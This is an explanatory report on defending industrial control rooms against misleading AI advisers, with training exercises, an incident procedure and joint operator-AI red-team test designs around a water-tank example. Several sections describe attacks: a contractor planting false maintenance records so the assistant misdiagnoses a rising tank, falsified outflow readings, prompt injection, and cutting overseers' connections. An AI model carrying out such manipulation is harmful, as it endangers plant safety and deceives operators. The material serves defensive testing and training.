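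*The future of information security incident management training*, based on two and a half years of fieldwork in Norwegian power companies, found that the companies gave incident response training low priority. Better material is now available from Norway's petroleum safety regulator, Havtil, whose *Training materials in the field of ICT security for industrial ICT systems* includes exercises on a network intruder, an insider and a loss of communication. A plant with an AI adviser could adapt the intruder exercise by having the intruder insert false maintenance records.

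### Training for the operator's own job

Role-specific training would use the plant's own screens, instruments and AI tools. For the water tank, it could cover four skills:

| Skill | Exercise | What a good operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising manipulated data | The level stays at 6 m while 120 cubic metres an hour flow in and 100 flow out | Notices the contradiction within a few minutes |
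| Knowing when the AI fails | The outflow meter stops and the forecast continues with last month's average | Stops relying on the forecast |
| Checking the AI against other sensors | The AI blames a drifting sensor for a real rise | Compares the flows and sends someone to the wall gauge |
| Working without the AI | The assistant is off for a whole shift | Estimates the time to overflow by hand |

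CISA and its partner agencies recommend teaching staff how to check AI output against other sensors and what to do when the output is invalid. They also think operators should understand the conditions that make an AI system unreliable and how many false alarms it produces relative to real events. A page of examples for each tool would probably be more useful than a general lecture on machine learning. For the overflow forecast, the page might include the facts that small meter errors matter most when inflow and outflow are nearly equal, and that nobody has retrained the model since the plant replaced its outlet pump.

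The exercises should also include correct advice. If the AI is wrong in every drill, operators can pass by always rejecting its advice, and might then ignore a true overflow warning at work. An instructor could run the sensor-drift exercise twice, once with a real rise and once with a faulty sensor, so that operators have to check the other instruments to tell which diagnosis is right.

Working regularly without the AI is meant to keep operators from gradually losing their manual skills. An operator who works 15 shifts a month could do one of them, or about 7%, without it, but there seems to be no evidence on how often is enough. To keep the training from causing the kind of accident it is supposed to prevent, the shift should have full staffing and an experienced colleague present, and the crew should be able to bring the AI back if a fault becomes too much to handle.

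### How many plants could run by hand?

Working without an AI adviser is much easier than working without the central control system, but a crew may have to do both if an attacker has compromised the HMI as well as the AI. The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* that only 15% of respondents to a survey could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The figure comes from *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report to US policymakers that the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, published on 17 November 2026.

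Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* that the SANS Institute, a company that sells cybersecurity training, asked 696 people whether their critical processes could maintain safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Fifteen percent said they were fully capable and 34% partly capable, while 40% did not know. Only 11% gave any other answer, so it would be wrong to conclude that 85% of plants can't run manually for two days.

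The large share of "don't know" answers may partly reflect whom SANS asked. Zorz describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Hinton (2026) calls them industrial security professionals in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* Someone who monitors a plant's network may not know how long its operators could manage the valves by hand. The 15% figure also rests on the respondents' own estimates rather than a test. Companies that sell industrial security products sponsored the survey.

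SANS reported in 2023 that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running their systems in a reduced or manual way during an attack. The much lower 2026 figure doesn't necessarily show a decline, because the 2023 question included reduced operation and set no 48-hour minimum. A plant could have answered yes in 2023 and been "partly capable" in 2026 without becoming less prepared.

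Forty-eight hours is not an extreme requirement, since Hinton reports that 31% of the ransomware incidents in the survey kept a facility or system down for eight to 30 days. At the water works, opening one valve by hand is simple, but running ten tanks around the clock might need three times the usual staff and a written record of how each valve behaves. In the same survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk.

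Rehearsals often leave out the people who would do this work. Security executives told SANS they require IT security staff in 83% of their industrial exercises but plant managers and frontline operators in only 58%. SANS recommends testing the plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*). For the tank, the test should show whether someone can reach the valve, turn it and report the gauge reading before the water reaches 8 metres.

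### A procedure for suspected false AI advice

Because the nuclear crews had no cyber procedure, Nystad recommends procedures that specify whom to tell and make operators consider an attack as a possible cause. CISA and its partners want incident plans to cover both attacks on an AI system and its failures, including how to bypass or replace it. The model procedure below combines this advice, but nobody has tested it with operators. It assumes that the tank's level reading is rising and the AI attributes the rise to a drifting sensor.

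1. Stabilise the plant. The operator halves the inflow to 60 cubic metres an hour. If the outflow really is 100, the level will now fall by 2 metres an hour.
2. Compare independent indications. A colleague reads the wall gauge twice, ten minutes apart, and the operator asks the next station how much water it is receiving.
3. Set the AI aside. The operator hides its advice on every screen, tells the crew, and works from the ordinary alarm list and written procedures.
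4. Notify the SOC. The operator or supervisor reports what the AI advised, which readings contradict it and what the crew has done.
5. Preserve the logs. An engineer copies the AI's inputs, outputs and retrieved documents, along with the controllers' logs, before anyone resets or updates the equipment.
6. Restore the AI only after checks. Someone outside the shift confirms what went wrong, removes the cause and tests the system on known faults.

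Halving the inflow is a better start than closing the inlet, because a tank at 6 metres then takes three hours to run dry instead of 72 minutes. The crew can also check whether the valve responded to the command by reading the gauge twice, ten minutes apart. The water should fall by about 33 centimetres in that time. If it keeps rising, the crew should close the valve by hand.

Operators need the authority to set the AI aside without asking a manager, since hesitation could use up the time they have gained. CISA and its partners advise plants to agree with suppliers on when the plant can disable AI features, and to keep that control with the operator. Hiding the AI's advice is usually better than shutting down the server, which could destroy evidence. The plant should also know what else depends on the AI. If it ranks the alarms, switching it off might suddenly leave the operator with hundreds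 of unsorted ones.

The crew should notify the SOC before it knows whether the cause is an attack or a fault. Staff at the Polish heat plant assumed a contractor had made a mistake, reset the controllers and lost their logs. A reset may still be the right choice if people are in danger, but if there is time, someone should first copy the logs or at least photograph the screens.

Restoring the AI from a backup can bring the problem back. If someone planted 12 false maintenance records on Monday, Tuesday's backup contains them. After removing them, engineers could replay the readings from the incident to see whether the diagnosis changes, then run the AI for a few days without showing its advice to operators. When nobody finds the cause, the plant might restore the functions that did not fail, such as searching manuals, and leave the tank diagnosis switched off.

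### Why control rooms and security teams disagree

Nystad describes a control room concerned with safety and a physical process, and a security operations center (SOC) concerned with security and a more abstract digital system. When a reading looks strange, the operator thinks the water may be at the wrong level, while the security analyst thinks someone may be in the network. Each group has trouble explaining its risks to the other.

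Operators and SOC analysts also look at different evidence. *Frontline responders* (Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 32 industrial security professionals about signs of an intrusion. All of them rated network traffic as highly important, while data from field devices was hard to collect and integrate. A SOC might therefore see nothing unusual when an assistant retrieves a planted record, even though the operator can see that the assistant's advice contradicts the flow meters. In a second survey, of 20 professionals, respondents described communication gaps between security and production teams and so many alerts that analysts could overlook important ones. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) likewise describes an overwhelming number of false alarms in SOCs generally. Analysts could therefore give low priority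 to a vague call from a control room about "odd advice".

The worst conflicts between analysts and operators are likely to be over what to do next, when both make reasonable requests and at least one can't wait. An analyst who finds a suspicious server may want to disconnect it at once, but if the tank's readings pass through that server, the operator will no longer be able to monitor the water. The operator may want to reset a controller immediately, which would erase evidence the analyst needs.

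Many plants don't have a security operations center (SOC) whose staff understand their equipment. In SANS's *The 2024 State of ICS/OT Cybersecurity* (2024), only 31% of respondents had a SOC with industrial capabilities. Gnanasekaran, Nilsen and Heegaard, in *A Comparative Study of Security Operations Center Models for Operational Technology*, found several arrangements in 14 interviews, including SOCs run by an outside company or an equipment vendor. A vendor's analyst may know the controller very well but not know that a tank it controls supplies a hospital.

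The control room and the SOC can settle some of this in advance. They could agree that nobody disconnects equipment carrying live readings without the shift supervisor's consent, and list the actions an analyst can take alone, such as blocking a contractor's login. They could also agree that the control room's first message should give the analyst something to investigate and a limit to respect, for example: "The AI diagnosed a faulty level sensor, but the wall gauge confirms the rise. We have halved the inflow. Do not disconnect the flow meters."

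Joint exercises would show whether the agreement works. Chowdhury and colleagues found that participants often considered team and communication skills underdeveloped, and people can't practise those skills in a course they take alone. The crew also has to be ready to act without an answer, because respondents to the 2026 SANS survey detected only 41% of incidents within 24 hours, and the tank's operator has two hours to act.

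### The cost of preparing for rare events

Training can make operators suspect attacks that aren't happening. Suppose the water works has 200 instrument faults a year and one attack in ten years. If trained operators suspect an attack in 5% of faults, they will wrongly suspect one 100 times in a decade and detect at most one real attack.

The time lost to false suspicions depends almost entirely on how operators respond. If they spend 20 minutes reading the wall gauge each time, the total is about 33 hours over ten years. If each false suspicion leads to a four-hour shutdown, the plant loses almost 17 days. Asiri and colleagues note that security software can cause unnecessary emergency shutdowns by misreading industrial network traffic, and a nervous crew could also shut a plant down unnecessarily. In air traffic control, false suspicion could be deadly. Hagl and colleagues consider the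 risk of treating a real aircraft as fake too great to leave the decision to software alone, but a trained controller could make the same mistake.

Experiments have hardly measured how often operators suspect an attack when there is none. IFE's study of eight nuclear operators used deliberately ambiguous faults, so suspecting an attack can't be counted as a mistake, and the study of seafarers included no voyage without an attack. The published scores from Malmö combine missed attacks with wrong answers.

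Extra checking can also slow the response to ordinary faults. In a fast fault, such as a turbine trip, operators should carry out the emergency procedure first and investigate a possible attack only after the plant is stable. Checking a second instrument is good practice in slow faults, even when nobody suspects an attack.

Plants have reason to teach operators to respond to contradictory readings rather than to look for hackers. In a few of the simulator sessions that crews already attend, an instructor could include a false reading or a wrong AI diagnosis among many ordinary faults. The extra cost would be small, and crews would get used to checking without expecting an attack every time. Such training is worth having even if attacks remain rare, since according to Hinton human operators noticed 20% of the incidents in the SANS survey. If crews take longer to handle ordinary faults after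 the training, the plant should simplify the checks.

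## How can operators and AI be tested together?

A wrong recommendation does no harm if the operator catches it, but it can flood a pump room if the operator believes it. Testing the AI model alone shows how often it gives bad advice, and testing the network alone shows whether an intruder can get in. The outcome that matters depends on the operator as well:

chance of harm = chance that the attack corrupts the advice × chance that the operator acts on the corrupted advice

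Testing models alone can make the more harmful assistant look safer. Suppose a water company is choosing between two assistants, and in tests of the models alone, the same attack produces false advice 10% of the time with assistant A and 4% of the time with assistant B. Operators act on A's false advice, which is clumsy, 10% of the time, and on B's, which comes with a fluent explanation, 50% of the time. The attack therefore causes harm 1% of the time with A and 2% of the time with B. A network test would miss the problem if the attacker were a contractor who used authorized access to add false maintenance records.

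### Testing against an objective

In a penetration test, testers attack a system with its owner's permission. They usually count an attack as successful if they gain access they shouldn't have, steal data or disrupt a service. In July 2026, Allahbakhsh and colleagues proposed that, for systems that use AI, an attack should also count as successful if it makes the AI behave in a way that violates an operational objective, even if the attacker never breaks into a computer.

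Their method has six steps, which would look like this for the water tank:

1. Define the objective. "The system should be safe" is too vague to test. "The tank must not overflow, and nobody recalibrates its level sensor without reading the wall gauge" is specific enough.
2. List the AI outputs that affect the objective, such as the diagnosis, the alarm ranking and the shift summary.
3. List what the assumed attacker could influence. A contractor might be able to add maintenance records but not change the model.
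4. Decide in advance what counts as failure, such as an operator leaving the inflow unchanged until the water reaches 7.5 metres.
5. Run the scenario without the attack to confirm that the AI gets it right, then run it many times with the attack, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.
6. Report the attacker's access, the number of trials, the success rate, the model version, the documents it retrieved and what the operator did.

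This method separates results that a pass-or-fail test would combine. If planted records lead operators to recalibrate the sensor while the water rises, the attack has succeeded. If the records change the diagnosis but the operators read the gauge and cut the inflow, Allahbakhsh and colleagues would call the result a "behavioral susceptibility", which may still need monitoring or limits on the AI. If no attack works, other attacks that weren't tested might still work.

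The proposal also treats human oversight as a security control that can fail, like a firewall. Allahbakhsh and colleagues expect oversight to work better when operators have independent evidence, can see where the advice came from, and have the time and authority to challenge it. A plant could test this by giving some operators the wall gauge reading and withholding it from others. Ditz and colleagues point out that an attacker could also cut remote overseers' network connection so that they can't intervene. Another test could therefore make the inlet valve stop responding to on-screen commands and measure how long the operator takes to send someone to close it by hand.

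The proposal is sensible, but it rests on a worked example of a security assistant, not an experiment. Allahbakhsh and colleagues leave open how to test operators and AI together and how much evidence is enough to call an attack successful. Anyone designing a test for the tank has to answer both questions.

### A test for the tank

Suppose operators work in a simulator where the water in a tank starts at 7 metres and rises 1 metre an hour, so the tank will overflow in an hour. They can open the flow readings, change the inflow and ask a colleague to read the wall gauge. The water really is rising in every condition below.

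| Condition | AI's diagnosis | Flow readings (in, out) | What could reveal the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, true readings | None | 120, 100 | The flows match the rising level |
| Correct advice | Real rise: cut the inflow | 120, 100 | The flows support the AI |
| Wrong advice | Sensor drift: recalibrate | 120, 100 | The flows contradict the AI |
| Falsified advice | Sensor drift: recalibrate | 120, 120 | Only the wall gauge or the next station |
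| No AI, false reading | None | 120, 120 | Only the wall gauge or the next station |

An operator cannot tell whether a false diagnosis came from an outdated model or from planted records. Testing both causes is worthwhile only if the attacker's version does something an accident probably wouldn't, such as removing the evidence against the diagnosis. Here the attacker also raises the outflow reading to 120, which makes sensor drift look plausible.

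The test needs two conditions without AI because a false outflow reading could mislead operators on its own. If 30% of operators let the tank overflow with the false reading alone, and 50% do when AI advice also attributes the problem to a faulty sensor, the advice accounts for the extra 20 percentage points. Comparing the correct-advice condition with the first condition shows what the AI contributes when it works.

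Each condition should run at low and high workload, which makes ten combinations. Making the work hard enough is not easy. In *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues had 31 students work through simulated reactor emergencies with an automated assistant. The assistant highlighted the exact instrument the student needed in the easier version and a larger area containing it in the harder version. The students' average workload rating barely changed, from 17.1 to 17.4 out of 100.

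For the tank, high workload could mean a pump failure elsewhere that sets off 40 alarms while the telephone rings. The researchers should try this on a few people first. A side task can also show how much attention operators have to spare. Watkins and colleagues asked students to watch 12 gauges and tap any that fell below 20%. The students caught only 58% of these drops, even though they rated the work as easy.

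### What to measure

The test should record five results: detection, time to detection, harmful actions, correct advice rejected and the final state of the plant.

An operator detects the problem when they question the diagnosis or check it against other evidence, even if they don't suspect an attack. Time to detection is measured from when the advice appears. The analysis must include operators who never notice. If five operators notice after four minutes and three never do, an average of four minutes describes only the five who noticed.

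Harmful actions include recalibrating the sensor without checking the gauge and leaving the inflow at 120 until the water reaches 7.5 metres. Researchers also need to count how often operators reject correct advice, because an operator who distrusts everything will reject every false diagnosis. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sorts air traffic controllers' responses to AI advice into accepting, overriding and modifying it. Modifying should be a separate category here too, because an operator who agrees to recalibrate the sensor but reads the wall gauge first has made the bad advice harmless. If researchers counted only acceptances, they would record this as a mistake.

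The researchers should record the final water level and whether the operator or the float switch stopped the inflow. They should also do a run with nobody at the controls, which the Sandia experiment lacked, to show how much the operators contribute.

Tests must report results for correct and wrong advice separately. Watkins and colleagues report an average accuracy of 94% on the 17 steps where students had to check an instrument. But the assistant was right on 15 of those steps, so a student who approved everything would have scored 88%. The 94% average could mean that students accepted none of the wrong advice or almost half of it. For these steps, the study's measure of dependence on automation also adds correct approvals to correct rejections, so a student who rejects wrong advice appears more dependent.

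### How many operators are enough?

Suppose eight operators receive the false diagnosis and all of them catch it. The true miss rate could still be about 31%. When nobody misses in *n* independent trials, the one-sided 95% upper limit is:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If operators really missed 31% of such cases, a group of eight would still catch them all about one time in 20.

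| Operators tested, with no misses | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With one miss among eight operators, the limit rises to 47%. A plant would need to test 93 operators with no more than one miss to bring it down to 5%.

Testing eight operators eight times each does not give 64 independent trials, because an operator who misses the first false diagnosis may be prone to miss others, and one who catches it will be looking for the next. If operators work as a crew and decide together, each crew counts as one trial, so 59 trials with crews of five would take 295 people.

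Comparing conditions takes even more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 40%, researchers would need about 80 operators in each condition, or 800 for all ten. They could reduce this number by testing each person in several conditions. Watkins and colleagues did this with their two workload levels, and calculated that 31 participants gave them a 77% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. This approach works for workload but not for reactions to an unexpected false diagnosis, because it would surprise each operator only the first time.

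Testing the two parts of the original formula separately takes less of the operators' time. Software can run the attack on the model thousands of times, and operators then need to see only the cases where it worked. If the attack corrupts at most 10% of the advice, and operators act on at most 31% of the corrupted advice, it causes harm at most about 3% of the time. If each of the two limits holds with 95% confidence, the combined limit holds with at least 90% confidence. Eight operators can therefore provide useful evidence, as long as they see a fair sample of the false advice and not just the clumsiest examples.

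### Students or operators, simple or full simulators?

Few plants could spare 59 licensed operators, so researchers often use other participants. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI at the right times, and 20 of them used novices. *Studying Control Room Operations on a Shoestring Budget* describes student participants as "inexpensive and ubiquitous" and argues for testing them on Rancor, a simplified reactor simulator from Idaho National Laboratory.

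How well students can stand in for operators depends partly on the simulator. Yang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Error Rate Depending on Operator Expertise and Simulator Complexity*, tested 36 operators from Korean nuclear plants and 36 students. On Rancor, a simple simulator, the students' error rate was 0.95% and the operators' was 0.59%. On a more complicated simulator, the students' rate rose to 1.68%, while the operators' rate was 0.51%, not a significant change. A study that uses only a simple simulator may therefore make students look more like operators than they would in a real control room.

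Yang and colleagues counted departures from written procedures, but the tank test measures whether people will refuse a bad instruction. Someone who follows a procedure faithfully might follow the AI just as faithfully, so a low error rate in the Yang study does not predict a good result in the tank test.

A full-scope simulator reproduces a whole control room. *A framework to collect human reliability analysis data for nuclear power plants* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) explains that studies in these simulators are expensive because researchers have to secure the facility, pay many operators and get plant experts to write scenarios and classify the results. Changing the screens is also difficult. Rancor's screens are easy to change, but it can measure only 12 of the 22 task types that one full-scope research programme records. The missing types include diagnosis, prediction and most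 communication within a crew. Diagnosis is the central task in the tank test, so Rancor would need changes before it could run a similar test.

*Cyberattack Scenarios for the Rancor Microworld Simulator* (Makrakis, 2022) describes tools that falsify the simulator's display and alter its plant values, and a plan to study whether operators can tell faults from cyber incidents. Adding an AI adviser seems feasible, but the simulator would still have only one person at the controls.

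IFE's *HAMMLAB* describes a laboratory with three full-scope reactor simulators, where researchers watch from a gallery as professional crews work. The laboratory records audio and video of each person, logs their actions with timestamps, and can track their eye movements. The recordings could show, for example, that a colleague talked an operator out of doubting the AI's diagnosis. People outside the control room can also connect to the simulators, so staff at a security operations centre could take part in the test.

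| Participants and simulator | Cost | What the test can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, simplified | Lowest | Which displays cause more mistakes, using large groups | No plant experience and no crew |
| Licensed operators, simplified | Moderate, mostly operators' time | Whether experience changes the result | Unfamiliar plant and no crew |
| Students, full-scope | High | How beginners cope with a realistic control room | Hard to separate bad advice from unfamiliar equipment |
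| Licensed crews, full-scope | Highest | Diagnosis, teamwork and use of real procedures | Too few crews to measure rare mistakes |

A sensible plan would use students to compare many displays and reject the worst, then test the most dangerous conditions with licensed operators. Testing students in full-scope simulators is probably the worst value. A water company with 12 operators could pool its results with other companies that use the same assistant, if they all run the same scenario. The final tests should use the company's own screens and procedures, because a reactor simulator can't show whether the company's staff would think to read the wall gauge.

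### Operators who expect an attack

Operators who know that a test involves false advice will look for it and will probably catch more of it than they would on an ordinary night shift. Hiding the test's purpose gives a more realistic result but means deceiving people who have to trust the plant's training staff afterwards.

Watkins and colleagues told students that the automation was highly reliable but not perfect, without saying when it would fail. A plant could tell operators that sessions may include faulty equipment and incorrect advice, ask for their consent, and explain the details afterwards. It should also agree not to use the results to discipline anyone, because operators who fear for their jobs may check everything during the test and go back to their usual habits the next day.

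As in training, the false diagnosis should appear among ordinary faults for which the AI gives correct advice, including a sensor that really is drifting. The first false diagnosis each person sees is the best guide to how they perform without a warning, so researchers should analyse it separately from later ones. They could also warn a random half of the operators about possible attacks to measure how much suspicion changes the result.

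A crew that has been tested may warn crews due to be tested later. Using several versions of the false diagnosis helps, as does asking crews afterwards what they had heard about the test. Even then, operators know that something usually goes wrong in simulator sessions, so the test will probably underestimate how often crews miss a false diagnosis on a quiet shift.

After the exercise, staff should explain how the false diagnosis worked and how often the real assistant is wrong, because an operator who has just let a simulated tank overflow may start rejecting good advice at work. The exercise should be run in a simulator or on a disconnected copy of the system, since a planted record in the live assistant could mislead someone who isn't taking part.

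### When do the results expire?

Allahbakhsh and colleagues warn that a test of an assistant can become out of date after a change to the model, the documents it retrieves or the way people work with it. For example, an update might halve the number of false diagnoses but make each explanation more persuasive. If operators acted on 20% of false diagnoses before the update and 50% after it, the total harm would rise by a quarter, although tests of the model alone would show an improvement.

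Repeating a 59-person trial after every monthly update would be impractical. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend running known attack scenarios before each change goes live. Software can do this without operators. For the tank, engineers could replay the planted records, the false outflow reading and a set of ordinary faults, then compare the model's new answers with its old ones. They should do this whenever the supplier updates the model or someone changes its instructions or document collection.

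If an update leaves the assistant's answers, confidence values and explanations essentially the same, the plant can reasonably keep relying on its earlier operator test results for a while. If the wording or the pattern of mistakes has changed, it should retest a small group of operators. It should run a full trial if the update adds a new display or allows the AI to do something new. The plant also needs to be able to keep the old version until these checks are complete, and should agree this with the supplier before buying the assistant.

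Test results can become outdated even when the software stays the same, because operators may grow complacent after a year of good advice. Companies could track this by giving each operator one unannounced false diagnosis a year during normal simulator training. With 60 operators across several companies, this would provide 60 trials a year, enough to show whether operators are becoming less likely to check the AI's advice.

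## What do laws, standards and official guidance require?

Few rules now in force require plants to protect their operators from misleading AI advice. The most detailed official guidance is voluntary, and the European Union's legal requirement for human oversight will not apply to critical infrastructure until December 2027. Older security standards focus on data and equipment. Standards for displays and alarms do cover operators, but they mostly address confusing screens rather than screens an attacker has tampered with.

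### The joint guidance of December 2025

Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published their guide to AI in OT on 3 December 2025. Its four principles are to understand AI and train staff in it, to decide whether AI suits the job, to set up governance and testing, and to build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. The agencies want owners to check whether an established tool would do before buying anything newer. For the water tank, a one-line calculation from the level and the flows might well be enough, and the plant would then have no AI forecast that someone could corrupt.

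The guide lists ten risks, two of which mainly concern operators. "Operator cognitive load" covers false alarms that distract operators and lead to further mistakes. "AI dependency" covers operators who miss safety information because the AI missed it, or who lose the skill to run equipment by hand. Under reliability, the agencies warn that AI can invent plausible falsehoods. They conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments".

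This wording covers decisions but not advice. If a chat assistant recommends closing the tank's outlet and the operator closes it, the operator made the decision, and the plant could claim to have followed the guidance. But the agencies also list false information given to decision makers as a cause of unsafe conditions, so a cautious plant would restrict a language model's safety advice as strictly as its safety decisions.

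The guide's worked example is a fictional AI system that predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The system is required to keep false alarms rare and give enough context to prevent fatigue. But its success is measured by 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness, and none of these would show whether staff caught its wrong predictions. The example names only one risk, replacing equipment too early, although a missed failure could be worse.

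The agencies state that following the document is voluntary. A plant can make parts of it binding through its contracts. For example, the agencies recommend requiring the vendor to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice.

### Does the guidance treat operators as a target?

The agencies' guidance addresses the human-AI interface as a security concern only indirectly. The agencies recognise that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data, models and software to produce wrong results, and they name prompt injection. They recommend secure development, careful integration and testing of the AI to address that risk, and staff training and monitoring to address cognitive load and dependency. They therefore treat attacks and operators' mistakes as separate problems, and no entry describes an attacker who corrupts the AI in order to mislead the operator.

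The advice on human oversight has the same weakness. The agencies list greater trust in the AI system as a benefit of involving operators, but that trust also helps an attacker who can corrupt the system. They recommend attacking the AI in tests to find its vulnerabilities, but don't suggest measuring whether operators believe the corrupted output. The US National Security Agency's summary of the guide (NSA, 2025) lists a human in the loop for critical decisions as one of six key mitigations, which treats the operator as a safeguard rather than someone who needs defending.

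In practice the gap is smaller, because the sensor checks and incident plans the agencies recommend help whether the AI's errors are accidental or deliberately caused. But a plant could follow the whole guide and still install an AI adviser without ever showing its operators falsified advice.

### The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

The EU AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to design the human-AI interface well. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, particularly where the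 system gives recommendations.

A green box reading "Sensor drift, 95% confidence", with the flow readings two pages away, would be hard to reconcile with the AI Act's requirement to keep operators aware of automation bias. On a weak reading, though, a small-print warning that AI makes mistakes would be enough. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, examine how hard the requirement will be to enforce and find that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a control room, the context may include things the AI's provider does not control, such as 40 simultaneous alarms or a shift that is one person short.

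Article 14 concerns risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse. Article 15, on cybersecurity, covers attacks and requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs. The joint guidance makes much the same division. A provider could work through both articles without asking whether an overseer would notice an altered output.

Providers were originally due to comply by 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the date to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared, and it covers quality management. A provider that follows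 a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirements, but no such standard yet existed for human oversight.

The regulation also lets a supplier keep selling a type of AI system without meeting the new obligations if it was on the market before the deadline and its design stays the same. An adviser launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years. Retraining the model might end the exemption, depending on whether it counts as a significant change to the design.

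### Which advisers will the Act cover?

The critical-infrastructure category covers AI used as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The list does not include chemical plants or air traffic centres, although future EU aviation rules must take the Act's requirements into account.

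How the regulation treats an adviser in one of the six areas depends mostly on whether it is a "safety component". Since the July amendment, a component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The regulation's preamble adds that a system meant solely for user assistance or optimisation has no safety function. An AI system sold to prevent tank overflows meets the purpose test. A chat assistant that finds procedures does not, but it might meet the failure test if a wrong procedure could flood a pump room while someone is inside. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary on the guidelines by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the failure test covers systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

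Other parts of the draft guidelines are narrower. According to another law firm, Cuatrecasas, a system counts as critical-infrastructure AI only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes systems that only inform or optimise. A vendor could describe many control-room advisory systems as only informing or optimising.

The Commission is firmer about human approval. Its draft states that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose is high-risk, and that a provider can't make a system low-risk simply by requiring a person to take part. Cuatrecasas adds that a system that produces a specific recommendation can't use the exemption for preparatory tasks. "Recalibrate the level sensor" is a specific recommendation, so a vendor could not avoid Article 14 by arguing that the operator makes the final decision.

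Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies to every company that uses AI at work, whatever the risk category. The July amendment weakened this duty, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. A water company could probably comply with a general course that doesn't mention its tank.

### Security, alarm and nuclear standards

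IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems. The part on system requirements, published in 2013, covers logins, protected communications and checks on inputs. It also requires control systems to be able to set their outputs to a preset state if an attack prevents normal operation. These measures would stop many of the attacks on displays described earlier, but not a contractor who logs in properly and adds a false maintenance record in the correct format, because the record would pass every check.

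NIST, the US standards institute, addresses deception more directly in its *Guide to Operational Technology Security* (SP 800-82). The 2023 edition's list of possible incidents includes sending operators false information to hide unauthorised changes or to make them take harmful actions. Stuxnet's replayed readings fit the first description, and the false fault in the Israeli laboratory test fits the second. The guide's countermeasures are mainly technical, such as dividing networks and controlling access, and private companies don't have to adopt them.

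NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) rules bind companies that run the larger parts of the North American grid. They cover access, staff training, network boundaries and incident response, but not the design of displays. They focus mainly on equipment whose loss or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. That limit works for circuit breakers, but it may exclude an AI advisory tool whose mistakes take effect the next day, such as one that reviews planned outages overnight.

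The main alarm-management standard, ISA-18.2, requires engineers to justify each alarm, give it a priority and review later changes. Its 2016 edition treats about six alarms an hour per operator, or 144 a day, as very likely acceptable. The outdated fault detector described earlier raised 31 alarms a day, of which only one was real. That is about a fifth of the acceptable number, so checking only the alarm rate would not reveal the problem. AI ranking also fits the standard poorly, because software that reorders alarms every minute sets priorities that no engineer has individually reviewed.

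US nuclear guidance covers operators most extensively. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff use NUREG-0700 to review displays, alarms and computerised operator support. Under a companion document, NUREG-0711, applicants should test a control room design with crews in a simulator, including when instruments fail. Separate cybersecurity rules for nuclear plants focus on protecting digital systems from attack.

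### Do the standards neglect operators' judgement?

Ditz and colleagues regard human oversight as an attack surface, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues want testers to treat it as a security control that can fail. On this view, security standards protect information on its way to operators but neglect how an attacker can affect the operators' judgement. The agencies behind the joint guidance also criticise current international AI standards for being broadly designed for IT rather than OT.

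NIST's guide describes attackers who deceive operators into harmful actions, and the AI Act names automation bias, so the charge of neglect is too strong if it means that nobody thought of the problem. A narrower criticism is better supported, namely that none of the documents in the table requires a plant to show, before installing an AI adviser, that its operators would catch deliberately false advice.

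| Document | Status | Where it applies | What it asks of the interface | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance (2025) | Voluntary | AI in any OT | Understandable output, few false alarms, a way to bypass the AI | Attacks that work by misleading the operator |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from December 2027 for infrastructure | High-risk AI, including some in water and energy supply | Tools for oversight, awareness of automation bias, override and stop | Advisers that are not safety components |
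| IEC 62443 (2013 part) | Voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it | Industrial control systems | Logins, protected messages, checked inputs | False content from a valid login |
| NIST SP 800-82 (2023) | Voluntary for private companies | OT generally | Protection against false information | Tests of how operators respond |
| NERC CIP | Binding | Larger parts of the North American grid | Controlled access to critical systems | Display design and slow-acting advice |
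| ISA-18.2 (2016) | Voluntary | Process industries | Justified alarms at a manageable rate | Alarms that an attacker falsifies or reorders |
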